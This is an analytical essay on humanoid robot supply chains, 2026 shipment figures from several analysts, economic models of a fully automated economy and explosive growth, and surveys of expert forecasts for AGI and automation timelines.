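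Complex hands would make the shortage worse. Tesla's current Optimus has about 50 actuators (motor units that move joints) in each hand. If other makers copy this design, the number of reducers per robot could triple or more. Physical Intelligence's results suggest that simple grippers may be enough for warehouses and light manufacturing.

Suppliers can also make more reducers. Production requires precision of a few micrometres but no clean rooms, and Chinese companies are expanding quickly. Denain and Rivière expect output to at least quadruple by 2030 without a shock, and consider a 10- to 30-fold increase plausible with one.

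For the end of 2030, three years after the shock, they call a rate of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable and 5 to 10 million plausible. More than 15 million would require unusually favorable conditions and probably robots with simple hands. If output kept doubling every nine months from 200,000, it would reach 3.2 million by then, so the clearly achievable range requires no acceleration, but it does require enough demand for that many humanoids.

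The forecast also assumes unlimited money and ordinary human managers and workers. It leaves out robots building robots, which could make growth much faster once enough capable robots exist.

### What happened in 2026

Counterpoint Research (2026) counted more than 22,000 humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as many as a year earlier, which means shipments doubled about every six months. Another 16,000 shipped in the third quarter, bringing the total for the first three quarters to more than 38,000, according to Counterpoint's latest figures, reported in DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026) ("Global humanoid shipments pass 16,000 in the third quarter of 2026").

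Growth may have slowed a little. Third-quarter shipments were about 45% higher than the first-half average of 11,000 a quarter, which implies a doubling time of roughly eight months. One quarter is too short to establish a trend, but if shipments now double every nine months, they will reach an annual rate of about 230,000 by the end of 2027, close to Denain and Rivière's starting point.

Analysts disagree about the totals. For the first half of 2026, Smart Analytics Global counted 19,100 humanoids worldwide, while a Chinese industry alliance counted more than 30,000 from Chinese makers alone, according to *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026). *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (Koetsier, 2026) reports a total of nearly 25,000 from the research firm IDC. Estimates for 2025 range from 13,000 (Omdia, cited in Fortune, 2026) to more than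 18,000 (IDC, 2026).

The firms' figures differ partly because a count can include or leave out prototypes and robots that a company makes for its own use. Morgan Stanley's forecast for China counts only sales to outside buyers, according to the Shanghai Stock Exchange (2026). China's share of the market also depends on the definition. TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026) also uses IDC data but gives a much lower share than Koetsier's 95%, probably because one figure is based on where the customers are and the other on where the makers are. All the firms agree that shipments have grown several-fold in a year.

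The larger doubt is whether these robots do productive work. Counterpoint found that more than 60% of humanoids shipped in the first half went to entertainment, research and recording training data. Another 19% went to services such as guiding visitors. Manufacturing took 13% and warehousing 5%, so about 4,000 robots went to the kind of work that large automated production needs. By comparison, factories have installed more than 500,000 conventional robots every year since 2021, according to the International Federation of Robotics. DIGITIMES reports that shops, theme parks and public places drove most of the growth in humanoids in the third quarter.

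Smart Analytics Global estimates that industrial and commercial uses account for more than 70% of shipments (TechNode, 2026). The apparent conflict with Counterpoint's figures could arise because "commercial" may include robots that greet shoppers or are rented out to dance. Counterpoint's narrower categories are more useful here, though its forecast may have been too optimistic about factories. *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* predicted that logistics, manufacturing and carmaking would take 72% of the robots installed in 2027, which would require their share to quadruple within about a year.

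Market analysts expect growth to slow. Smart Analytics Global forecasts 500,000 humanoid shipments in 2030, according to TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share*, and IDC forecasts 510,000. Growth from about 50,000 in 2026 to 500,000 in 2030 would mean shipments double every 14 months. Investment in the Chinese industry has also fallen, from 35.4 billion yuan in June 2026 to 8.7 billion in October, according to Modern Robotics, which cites the business magazine Caixin.

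### Fremont and Liuzhou

Tesla began early production of Optimus in Fremont, California, in October 2026. Owens (2026), in *Tesla begins humanoid production in California*, reports that the company has installed the "vast majority" of a line that could make a million robots a year. Musk expects it to take "a year, maybe longer" to reach that rate. The line occupies space where Tesla used to build two car models. Musk announced the conversion early in 2026, so it took roughly as long as Denain and Rivière would expect for refitting a car plant.

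Tesla has not disclosed how many Optimus robots it has made. *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了* ("Optimus enters production, but Musk cools expectations for humanoids"; 易, 2026) notes that the company left the space for Optimus capacity blank in its quarterly report. The robot has about 10,000 parts, and Musk says the slowest part of the supply chain will determine the pace of production. If Optimus used six planetary reducers, like the robot in Epoch AI's study, making a million robots would require twice the world's present output of these reducers.

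The hands remain the hardest part to design and make durable. Musk now expects the first deliveries of Tesla's Optimus robot to customers in late 2027 (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*). Tesla plans to keep 10,000 to 20,000 of the early robots rather than sell them, and use them to practise tasks and produce training data.

Tesla's past targets are a reason for caution. It missed its target of making several thousand humanoid robots in 2025, and it planned to make 100,000 in 2026, according to Aichi Prefecture (2026) in Japan. With production starting in October, it would have to make about 10,000 a week to reach that number by the end of the year, which is half the production line's full design rate.

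UBTECH opened a plant in Liuzhou, southern China, on September 12, 2026, where it aims to build more than 10,000 legged and wheeled robots a year. Le Fil Robotique's *UBTECH met en service la super usine intelligente de robots humanoïdes* (2026) ("UBTECH opens its smart superfactory for humanoid robots") describes machines that tighten more than 2,000 fasteners per robot and carts that move parts between stations. Each finished robot then spends over four hours in tests of its joints, walking and load. These tests are sensible, but they probably would not have caught Agility's loose cable.

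The plant covers about 14,000 square metres, so its target is about 0.07 robots per square foot, fairly close to the 0.09 that Denain and Rivière assume. UBTECH also announced a pace of one robot every ten minutes, which it has so far confirmed only in simulation. At that pace, 10,000 robots would take 1,667 hours, less than a year of single shifts, and a plant running around the clock could make more than 50,000 a year. Demand may limit output before the factory's capacity does, since the company expects to ship 5,000 of its Walker S factory robots in 2026.

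### Robots compared with workers

The International Labour Organization estimates that around 900 million people worldwide work in farming and a little under 500 million in manufacturing. If humanoid output reached 10 million a year, the top of Epoch AI's plausible range, and each robot lasted five years, the world would eventually have 50 million of them. Working 20 hours a day at a quarter of human speed, each would do slightly less work than one full-time worker, and the fleet would do about 3% of the work of these 1.4 billion people. At full human speed, it would do about 12%.

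Robot arms could add to this, since many factory jobs don't require legs. If a demand shock shortened their doubling time to between 10 and 16 months, as Denain and Rivière suggest for mature types of robot, annual output would grow from under 700,000 at the end of 2027 to roughly 3 to 8 million three years later.

If annual output of humanoids reached 10 million and then doubled every year, makers would have built more than 1.4 billion within about seven years. But most of the world's farm workers earn far too little for the robots to be worth buying. At a wage of $1 an hour, the $75,000 robot in the payback example would take 41 years to pay for itself. Even Binder's $30,000 robot, working around the clock at human speed, would take more than three years.

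A rich country would need far fewer robots. The United States has around 15 million people in manufacturing and farming. About 4 million humanoids working at full human speed could supply the same hours, or 17 million at a quarter of that speed. If the plausible range for 2030 is right, the world could make 4 million in less than a year. The United States might not get them, though, because Chinese companies make nearly all humanoids and China is tightening its control of exports. According to Modern Robotics, sellers will need a licence from December 29, 2026 to export large legged robots, as well as joints and software for robots.

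## Economic models of a fully automated economy

Today the number of workers limits how much an economy gains from extra machines. If a bakery with ten workers buys a second oven, it can probably sell more bread, but a twentieth oven would stand idle because nobody would have time to use it. If the bakery could also buy machines that do the workers' jobs, the twentieth oven would be as useful as the second.

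The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* traces two well-known forecasts of explosive growth to the assumption that full automation ends diminishing returns to capital. Output can then keep rising for as long as owners add capital.

### Growth when machines do all the work

Suppose an economy makes a single product that can serve as a material, a machine or something to consume. Its growth rate is

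growth = s(1 − a)/k − d

Production uses up a share *a* of output as inputs, the way a bakery uses up flour. The rest is net output, and owners reinvest a share *s* of it. Each unit of yearly output needs *k* units of capital, and a share *d* of capital wears out each year.

Take invented values of a = 0.5, k = 0.6 and d = 0.1. If owners reinvest all net output (s = 1), the economy grows at

1 × (1 − 0.5)/0.6 − 0.1 ≈ 0.73 a year.

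At a steady growth rate, the doubling time is about 0.69 divided by that rate, which here is about 11 months. If owners reinvest only half (s = 0.5), growth falls to 32% a year and output doubles in about 26 months. By comparison, US income per person has grown by about 2% a year since 1870, doubling every 35 years, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026).

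A general income would have to come out of the net output that owners don't reinvest, so larger payments early on would slow growth and make later payments smaller. If owners reinvested 80% of net output instead of 50%, people could consume less at first, but the economy would grow so much faster that they would be consuming more after less than four years.

### Binder's input-output model

Binder's August 2026 essay applies this reasoning to real industries using input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. The latest detailed US tables are for 2017 and track 402 industries. Binder adds data on the buildings and equipment each industry owns and how quickly they wear out. He then replaces human labour with robots and computing, and adds one industry that makes the robots and another that runs the data centres. He explains the method in a longer series of posts,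 *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026).

The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the fastest rate at which such an economy can grow. It is the largest g for which the equation

x = Ax + Dx + gKx

has a solution with no negative outputs. Here x lists the yearly output of each industry, Ax is what production uses up, Dx replaces worn-out capital, and gKx is the new capital that lets every industry grow at rate g. For a single industry, this reduces to the earlier formula with s = 1.

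The solution also gives the mix of industries that lets the economy grow fastest. In that mix, machinery rises from 1.1% of output to 17.1% and construction from 4.7% to 19.5%, while goods that only consumers use disappear.

| Binder's assumptions | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour, plants run as they do today | 0.61 | 1.1 years |
| Robots and computing at expected cost | 0.56 | 1.2 years |
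| Robots and computing at ten times that cost | 0.33 | 2.1 years |
| Expected cost, plants run day and night | 0.79 | 0.9 years |
| The same, with dearer mining and fuel and with construction delays | 0.59 | 1.2 years |
| The same, with part of output going to consumers | 0.32 | 2.2 years |

Less detailed data for 16 rich countries give an average doubling time of 1.3 years, so the result is not specific to the United States.

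The speed of growth also depends surprisingly little on the price of robots. Binder expects a $30,000 robot that works around the clock to replace about four workers, which is $7,500 per worker. The $75,000 quarter-speed robot in the earlier payback example replaces about 0.9 of a worker, which is about $82,000 per worker. That is 11 times as expensive, close to Binder's case in which robots cost ten times as much and output still doubles in about two years. The cost and slowness of today's robots would therefore not prevent rapid growth by themselves, and the larger problem is that robots can't yet do most jobs.

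The cost of computing is much less certain. Binder assumes that a server costing about $425,000, including its share of the data centre, can replace about 130 workers. The number of workers comes from an estimate of the human brain's processing power, for which the plausible values span a factor of 10,000. If AI needed 100 times as much computing as Binder assumes, each server would replace only about one worker. In the comments on *The AI Industrial Explosion*, he accepts that a cost 1,000 times higher could slow growth considerably, although he expects costs to keep falling.

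All of these results assume that AGI already exists and can operate every machine the economy needs. They don't predict when that will happen. If AGI arrives in 2050, the first doubling begins then.

### Getting there from today's economy

The US economy currently makes too many consumer goods and services, and too few machines, to grow this fast immediately. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder uses a simpler model with 71 industries to find the quickest way to reach the faster-growing mix of output while keeping consumption at today's level. In the model, output of machinery and metals doubles within months. Utilities, mostly electricity, take the longest to expand because they are already large and need a lot of capital.

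| Growth in utilities | Plants run as they do today | Plants run day and night |
|---|---|---|
| Twice today's output | 4.3 years | 2.4 years |
| Four times | 6.2 years | 3.8 years |
| Eight times | 7.7 years | 4.9 years |

If new capital takes half a year to come into use and owners reinvest half of output, the first doubling in the day-and-night case takes 4.3 years and the second takes another 2.3. The number of robots passes 20 million around the fourth year, which Binder considers broadly comparable to Epoch AI's estimates of what suppliers could deliver.

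These times are probably too short, because investment in the model is optimal from the first day. Real investors would make mistakes and take time to believe in the opportunity. On the other hand, much of the economy might already have shifted towards automation by the time AGI arrived, which would save time.

Binder also considers how an economy would change its methods once labour was cheap. It would no longer need offices, and it might go back to older factory designs that used more workers and less machinery. A steel mill from 1947 tied up less capital per tonne of steel than a modern one, so it could be the better choice if robots made labour cheap. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, he estimates that such changes would cut the doubling time to between four and eight months. This estimate is more speculative, because it combines methods from different decades that nobody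 has run together.

### AI-directed workers and self-building factories

*The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough Forethought research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, reaches a similar result with much simpler calculations. Its title refers to the rapid growth that would follow if robot factories built more and better robot factories. Davidson and Hadshar expect this to happen in three stages, starting after AI has taken over cognitive work.

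In the first stage, people still do the physical work but AI directs them. A worker might wear a phone with a camera and microphone, and the AI would watch and give advice in real time. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this would make workers about twice as productive and companies about three times as productive. They add another doubling because office workers who had lost their jobs would move into manual work:

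2 × 3 × 2 = 12,

which they round to a tenfold increase in physical output.

The middle number, 3, looks too high. In the US data Binder uses, a factory at the 90th percentile makes only about 50% more from the same inputs than an average one. He thinks AI could close about a third of that gap. Replacing the 3 with 1.5 lowers the total gain to sixfold. Extra manual workers would also need machines and materials, so doubling a bakery's staff would not double its output if the ovens were already full. Even if a tenfold gain were possible, this stage would not be large automated production, because it depends on more human labour in factories.

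In the second stage, robots replace the workers and can build everything needed to make more robots. The number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double. Davidson and Hadshar use two methods to estimate how much faster it could double.

The first method compares the value factories add each year with the value of their physical capital. US manufacturing added $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of physical capital, so it would need about two years to produce the value of its own capital. Better management by AI could shorten this to a year or less. The two-year figure ignores compounding and wear. Compounding would shorten it to about 17 months, and including a depreciation rate of 10% as well would make it 22 months. More seriously, the figure leaves out the mines and power stations that factories depend on, though Binder's tables include them and still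 give about a year.

The second method estimates how soon a robot could pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works three times as many hours and is twice as productive would do $240,000 of work a year, so at a cost of $100,000 it would pay for itself in five months. Davidson and Hadshar lengthen this to between one and two years because a robot boom would need new factories. They then shorten it to about a year because AI would reduce the cost of design and management. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that growth could exceed the rate this payback time implies, because outside investors would also pay for robots.

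The note is inconsistent about the initial doubling time, giving it as about one year in some places and "a few years" in another. The difference is important for planning, since ten years of growth would bring about a thousandfold increase if each doubling took one year, but only about a tenfold increase if each took three.

The third stage is nanotechnology, in which tiny machines build larger ones. Davidson and Hadshar point out that fruit fly populations can double in days, and suggest that machines might eventually do the same. Fruit flies show that fast replication is physically possible, but they can't build industrial facilities such as steel mills, and nobody has designed a machine that small that could.

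### If one task in 20 still needs people

Some tasks may be hard to automate for a long time. Binder argues that workers freed from other tasks could do them. If people are still needed for one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before workers ran short.

Suppose 100 workers spread their time equally over 20 tasks, and machines take over 19 of them. Five workers are enough for the remaining task at today's output. The limit on growth then depends on how many of the other 95 can also do that task.

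| Freed workers who can switch | People available for the last task | Maximum output |
|---|---|---|
| 95 | 100 | 20 times today's |
| 45 | 50 | 10 times |
| 15 | 20 | 4 times |
| 0 | 5 | No increase |

Nearly everyone could switch to the last task if it is carrying boxes up stairs, but if it is repairing high-voltage equipment, the limit would be much lower until people had trained for it. Binder expects engineers to have automated the remaining tasks by the time output has grown 20-fold, which is a little over four doublings. If plants ran as they do now, that growth would take about nine years on his path from today's economy.

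If output in this example grew to 20 times today's level, all 100 people would be working again, even though each product would take a twentieth of the labour. This also matters for a general income, because a country could be extremely rich and highly automated without a shortage of jobs.

### Jones and Tonetti on weak links

*Past Automation and Future A.I.*, by the Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti (2026), makes the most developed case for slow growth. They call tasks that hold back everything else "weak links". Making one task endlessly productive does little if other tasks don't improve. For example, a phone company with perfect designs and no factory sells no phones.

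Their model measures this with σ, the elasticity of substitution, which is how easily more of one task can make up for a shortage of another. When σ is below 1, every task is essential. If machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share c of costs, output is multiplied by

(1/(1 − c))^(σ/(1 − σ)).

Jones and Tonetti use σ = 0.3. Software is about 2% of the US economy, so unlimited free software would raise output by less than 1%. For all cognitive labour, which they put at a third of the economy, the gain is

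1.5^0.43 ≈ 1.19,

or 19%. The choice of σ has a large effect. With σ = 0.5 the gain is 50%, and with σ = 0.75 output more than triples.

For machines that do 95% of tasks, the same formula gives an increase of about 3.6 times, lower than Binder's 20, because it assumes that nobody moves to the remaining tasks. If all the freed workers did, the increase would be another 20 times larger, or about 72-fold. For cognitive labour, moving every office worker into physical work would raise the gain from 19% to about 48%, even with no extra machinery. Weak links therefore limit the gain less than the 19% suggests if people can retrain, although retraining half the workforce would take years.

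Jones and Tonetti also simulate how automation could unfold. If it continues at the pace of the past 70 years, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% above their earlier trend. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060, unless people remain essential for some tasks. Infinite income is impossible, so the model is no longer usable at that point. In a newer version of the fast case, from *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026), growth reaches 13% by 2040.

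They therefore agree with Binder that growth would be explosive if machines did everything, but disagree about how long the last tasks will take to automate. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) also identifies this as the point of disagreement, but takes the opposing side. It forecasts that general-purpose robots will match a typical human worker around 2030 and that growth will reach at least 30% a year by 2040.

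The historical record supports Jones and Tonetti up to a point. US growth stayed near 2% as electricity, engines and computers spread through the economy. However, they measured past automation by asking ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over and when, a step they call "heroic". They also assume that new ideas help all tasks in a fixed pattern. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) objects that companies would direct research at the bottlenecks, because removing them would be most profitable.

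Robot trials suggest that both dates are doubtful. Figure's robots have a 56% success rate at chores in unfamiliar homes, which is far from general labour with only four years left until 2030. But that rate rose from 8% after training video was added, and such a large jump is hard to reconcile with a model in which the next 50 years resemble the last 70.

### Slow adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that the economic effects of AI will take decades to appear, according to Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*. Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, separates the invention of a method from the building of products, their early adoption, and the changes that people and organisations then make. A powerful AI model completes only the first of these steps. Earlier technologies did take a long time. The first commercial power station opened in 1882,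 but electricity did not overtake steam as the main source of mechanical power in the US economy until 1920, according to Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?*

Binder answers that slow adoption would delay an industrial explosion by a few years but would not stop it. He also thinks AGI would spread more easily than a machine, because a company could give it work as it would a new employee. "A few years" seems optimistic next to the 38 years electricity took. A delay that long would matter as much as a failure to someone who hopes to receive a general income.

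A few determined companies could start building a fully automated economy even if most others adopted nothing. Binder calculates that if investors put 13% of GDP each year into a separate, fully automated sector that reinvested all its output, total output would double in about five years. If they put in only 0.1%, or about $29 billion a year in the United States, it would take about 12 years. The delay is only about seven years because the new sector doubles about once a year, and seven doublings make up for an investment 130 times smaller.

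This reply works only if AGI is ready for physical work when it leaves the laboratory. Second Thoughts raises the possibility that it won't be, and that developers will need experience from real workplaces to build AGI at all. Slow adoption would then delay AGI itself, an effect that is not in Binder's model. This is fairly plausible because robot makers need data from working robots.

### Energy, materials and permits

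A rapidly growing economy would need more metal, mined from poorer ores. Copper ore contained about 2% copper in 1900 and contains about 0.5% today. Binder estimates that in an economy ten times as large, mining a tonne of copper would take about 3.3 times as much capital. But mining is about 1% of US output, so higher metal costs would barely change the growth rate. Aluminium can also replace copper in most wiring.

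Energy is a larger constraint. Cheap oil would largely run out by the time the economy had grown fourfold, and burning enough coal to replace it would be disastrous for the climate. In Binder's day-and-night case, switching entirely to nuclear power lowers growth from 0.79 to 0.50, a doubling time of about 17 months. Solar power with batteries gives 0.45, or about 18 months. The solar figure assumes only four hours of storage. Binder agreed with a reader that this is far too little, so a solar economy would grow more slowly.

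Permits may be harder to deal with than geology. For the detailed construction times in his third part, Binder assumes that AGI eliminates regulatory delays completely, which seems unlikely while people still make the rules. His simplified equation for construction delays can show how much this matters. If new capital takes T years to come into use, the growth rate g satisfies

g = 0.79 × e^(−gT).

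A delay of five years lengthens the doubling time from 11 months to 2.9 years, and a delay of ten years lengthens it to 4.3 years. With either delay, output would still grow several times faster than it does today. Governments would have to refuse permission, rather than delay it, to stop the growth.

Binder thinks some government would always allow full automation, because doing so would make its country far richer than its neighbours. He is probably right that a worldwide ban would be hard to maintain. But a general income in the United States would depend on output that the US government could tax or own, so a boom in another country would be of limited help.

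*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) assessed nine objections of this kind and judged most of them unlikely to be decisive. It concluded that explosive growth was plausible if AI could broadly replace human labour, but that high confidence in this was not justified. The main uncertainties it left open included regulation and physical bottlenecks. Binder has since made more progress on the bottlenecks than on regulation.

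### Who would buy the output

Growth could also stop if nobody wanted the goods. One reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* asked who would buy a car every other day. Another replied that growth does not require consumers, since countries could use their factories to compete in an arms race. Binder argues that if two competing countries start out equal and one reinvests everything while the other reinvests half, the first will have about twice the output after two years.

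There would probably be enough useful things to make for the first few doublings, since Binder estimates that even a tenfold increase would not give everyone a wealthy American's living standard. But if wages fell and owners kept the profits, most households could not afford what the factories could make. A general income would then help keep factories busy as well as support the people who received it.

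Without a general income, the economy could still grow through investment and military spending, but most people would gain little. Output is therefore a poor measure of how close a country is to affording one. An economy that doubles every year by building only machines, mines and power stations would at first have no more bread or housing to distribute.

### What the models say about timing

*Forecasts of AI Growth* (2025) lists two estimates of how much AI would add to yearly growth, published within two months of each other in 2024. Korinek and Suh estimated 18% by modelling an economy with AGI, while Daron Acemoglu estimated 0.07% over the next ten years without AGI. The two estimates can both be right, because only the first assumes that AI can do nearly everything.

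| Model | What drives automation | Does it estimate when automation arrives? |
|---|---|---|
| Binder | AGI exists from the start | No |
| Davidson and Hadshar | AI can already do cognitive work | No, only the order of the stages |
| Jones and Tonetti | Past rates of automation | Yes |
| *GATE* (2025) | Growth in computing | Yes |
| *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) | Growth in computing | Yes |
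| Acemoglu | Tasks worth automating within ten years | Only for those ten years |

*GATE*, a model from Epoch AI, links the growth of computing to the share of tasks that AI can do, and then to investment and output. Users can simulate many scenarios, so any date it produces depends on the values they choose.

In an example from *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, machines take over cognitive work after about 11.5 years and physical work after about 92. The gap is long because the example assumes that physical work needs ten million times as much computing as cognitive work and that the supply of computing grows by only 22% a year. If the supply doubled every year instead, the gap would shrink from about 81 years to 23. The example starts with a world supply of 10^22 calculations a year, but the single server in Binder's model could do almost 100 times that many. The example illustrates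 how physical work could hold back automation, but its dates are not credible as a forecast.

Acemoglu's estimate is an earlier position that AI has partly overtaken. He assumed that companies would find it worthwhile to automate about 4.6% of tasks within ten years and would save about 14% of the cost of each:

0.046 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066,

or 0.66% over the decade. Aghion and Bunel, using much the same approach with different inputs, estimated gains about ten times as large, according to Jones and Tonetti.

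Binder criticises Acemoglu for essentially assuming that AI stays at its 2023 abilities. This criticism looks stronger now than it would have in 2024, because the 50% time horizon has since grown from minutes to about a working week, and researchers at the leading AI companies have largely stopped writing their own code. It would be surprising if only 4.6% of tasks were worth automating by 2034. But we can't yet settle the matter from productivity figures, because even Aghion and Bunel's extra 0.7 percentage points a year would be hard to distinguish from normal economic fluctuations.

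## Surveys, forecasts and how earlier forecasts turned out

The largest survey of AI researchers produced two very different dates for what looks like the same event. The 2,778 respondents, surveyed in October 2023, had recently published in leading AI journals or conferences. About 1,700 of them forecast when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined forecast reached a 50% chance in 2047. Another 774 forecast when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined forecast did not reach 50% until 2116.

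### Why the two dates differ

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, call this gap surprising because an occupation consists of tasks. If machines could do every task, they could do every occupation, so the two dates should be about the same. The researchers had also told both groups to consider what was feasible and ignore adoption.

The wording probably changed what people had in mind. The occupations group first had to forecast the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought of the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date than someone thinking about tasks in general. Only the tasks group was told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. In an earlier version of the paper, Grace,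 Stewart and colleagues (2024) also suggest that people may have included physical work when they thought about occupations but not tasks, or may have forecast adoption despite instructions not to. The researchers say they do not know what caused the gap.

The jobs people named as the last to be automated are evidence against the idea that they left physical work out of "tasks". The most common category was computer and mathematical work, with 91 answers, followed by science, health care, management and the arts. No manual trade was in the top five. If people did leave physical work out, the 2047 forecast is mainly about software and has little to do with factories.

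An older survey supports the idea that the last few jobs push the date back. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, asked people at three AI conferences in 2018 what share of paid human tasks machines could do at the time. The median answer was 21.5%. Respondents gave a 50% chance of reaching 90% in 25 years and 99% in 50 years, so they expected the rise from 90% to 99% to take as long as the rise from 21.5% to 90%.

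The forecasts also depended on how the question was asked. Grace and colleagues asked half of their respondents for the year in which the chance would reach 50%, and the other half for the chance by certain years. On the tasks question, the first method gave a date 17 years away and the second gave one 34 years away. The date of 2047 combines the two. A similar survey in 2022 had produced 2060, so the forecast moved 13 years earlier in a little over a year. These dates are too unstable for a government to rely on when planning a general income.

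### AGI by 2050, with conditions

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel that surveys the same people repeatedly, including 339 experts from universities, companies and policy institutes. Members of the public and "superforecasters", people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments, answer the same questions.

In forecasts made between April 20 and May 11, 2026, the panel's median date for the arrival of AGI was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). The question defined AGI as a commercial system that beats 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. AGI would count as having arrived once most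 of the panel agreed that it had.

The date of 2050 also applies only if AGI arrives before 2100, to which the median expert gave an 80% chance. If we treat the median answers as one person's forecast, the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is

0.8 × 50% = 40%,

and it reaches 50% in about 2057. This is still not a date for automated factories. A system that met the definition could design a bakery but might be unable to clean one.

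The leaders of the main AI companies expect much faster progress than the panel does. Murphy and colleagues summarise the leaders' public statements as forecasts of human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029. They contrast these with the panel's 2025 forecasts, in which the average expert gave a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030 and a 28% chance of "slow" progress.

Those percentages are hard to interpret because the experts were forecasting what share of the panel would choose each description at the end of 2030. Someone who was certain that progress would be moderate, but expected 23% of colleagues to call it rapid, would have answered 23%. The experts probably do differ from company leaders, since the 2050 date also supports this, but the 23% is not good evidence of how large the difference is.

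### Growth and jobs

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) separated forecasts about AI from forecasts about the economy. The respondents were 69 leading economists, 52 AI industry and policy experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public, according to the Forecasting Research Institute (2026). They answered between mid-October 2025 and the end of February 2026.

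The median forecast in every group was for the US economy to grow by 2.5% a year, which is above the official and private forecasts of about 2% but far from explosive growth. The respondents then considered a rapid scenario, in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030 and robots can assist in any home or factory in the world. In that scenario, economists expected growth of 3.5% a year and expected 55% of adults to be working or looking for work in 2050, compared with 62% now. Across the expert groups, respondents attributed about half of that fall, or roughly 10 million jobs, to AI.

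These forecasts contradict Binder's if the rapid scenario means full automation. At 3.5% growth a year, output doubles in 20 years, while in most of his cases it doubles in one or two. But robots that "assist" in factories may still need people beside them, so it is unclear whether the economists were forecasting the economy he models.

Their forecasts are also compatible with large automated production, because US factories and farms employ so few people that most adults could still have jobs if machines did all of that work. Modest growth doesn't rule out a general income either. If the economy grew by 3.5% a year instead of 2.5% from 2026 to 2050, output would be about 26% higher by the end, and a payment of $1,000 a month would cost 11% of today's GDP.

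The panel gave somewhat higher numbers in June and July 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports a median forecast of 5% growth in advanced economies in 2050 if AI progress is rapid, and a one-in-ten chance that growth reaches at least 10%. For developing countries, experts expected growth to stay near 6%. Some argued that robots would bring manufacturing back to rich countries, which would help a general income in the United States and hurt the countries that now make its goods.

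Karger and colleagues found that experts disagree mostly about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it will exist. Better tests of AI would therefore resolve only a small part of this disagreement. On policy, 71.8% of economists supported retraining workers for AI but only 37.4% supported a universal basic income, whereas the public favoured both.

We can't learn much about robots alone from this study, because each scenario combined them with software. Someone who expected excellent software and clumsy robots had to choose whichever scenario fitted best overall. The average economist gave a 61.4% chance of at least moderate progress by 2030, and the moderate scenario included robots that wash dishes as fast as people. Even the slow scenario had robots that could unload dishwashers in some homes as cheaply and reliably as a person. *Explaining a subtle but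 important error in the LEAP survey* objects to treating this baseline as certain. It cites Adam Jonas, a Morgan Stanley analyst known for his optimism about robots, who thinks a humanoid for general household chores is about a decade away.

### Forecasts about robots

Most forecasts about robots come from people who have something to sell. Smy reports in *Car factory with only robots building cars could open by 2030* that Pedro Pacheco of the research firm Gartner expects a car plant with no production workers by "the end of this decade". Gartner sells advice about new technology, so it benefits when companies believe large changes are close. Analysts at Warburg Research, which advises investors, also see carmakers moving towards humanoids.

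Gartner's Marco Sandrone says that installing wiring harnesses and interiors is the only work in car plants not yet fully automated, but these jobs still occupy many of a plant's workers. Two carmakers have more modest plans. Hyundai intends to use its Atlas humanoids at a plant in Georgia from 2028, and Mercedes-Benz's production chief expects "at least some humanoid robots in production" around 2030.

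The best-known sales forecast comes from Bank of America, which, like other investment banks, can earn fees when robot companies raise money. Lichtenberg (2026), in *More people will own a humanoid robot than a car by 2060*, gives its figures as 90,000 humanoids shipped in 2026, 1.2 million in 2030 and 3 billion in use by 2060. Only nine months after the forecast, the 2026 figure already looks too high. Counterpoint counted about 38,000 shipped in the first three quarters, so makers would have to ship about 52,000 in the fourth, more than three times as many as in the third.

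The 2060 figure of 3 billion robots in use does not require especially fast growth. If each robot lasted ten years, keeping that many in use would take 300 million new ones a year, or 250 times the bank's forecast for 2030. Annual production would have to double about eight times in 30 years. It is unclear whether people would want that many robots, since the bank expects 62% of them to be in homes, where robots have done worst.

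The investment bank Goldman Sachs has forecast a humanoid market of up to $38 billion by 2035, according to Robotics and Automation News (2025). At $20,000 each, that would be 1.9 million robots, a number that would be passed in 2031 at the growth rate Bank of America forecasts. ABI Research, which sells market reports, expects nearly 13 million robots to be in use by 2030, but its total includes mobile robots and exoskeletons as well as factory arms.

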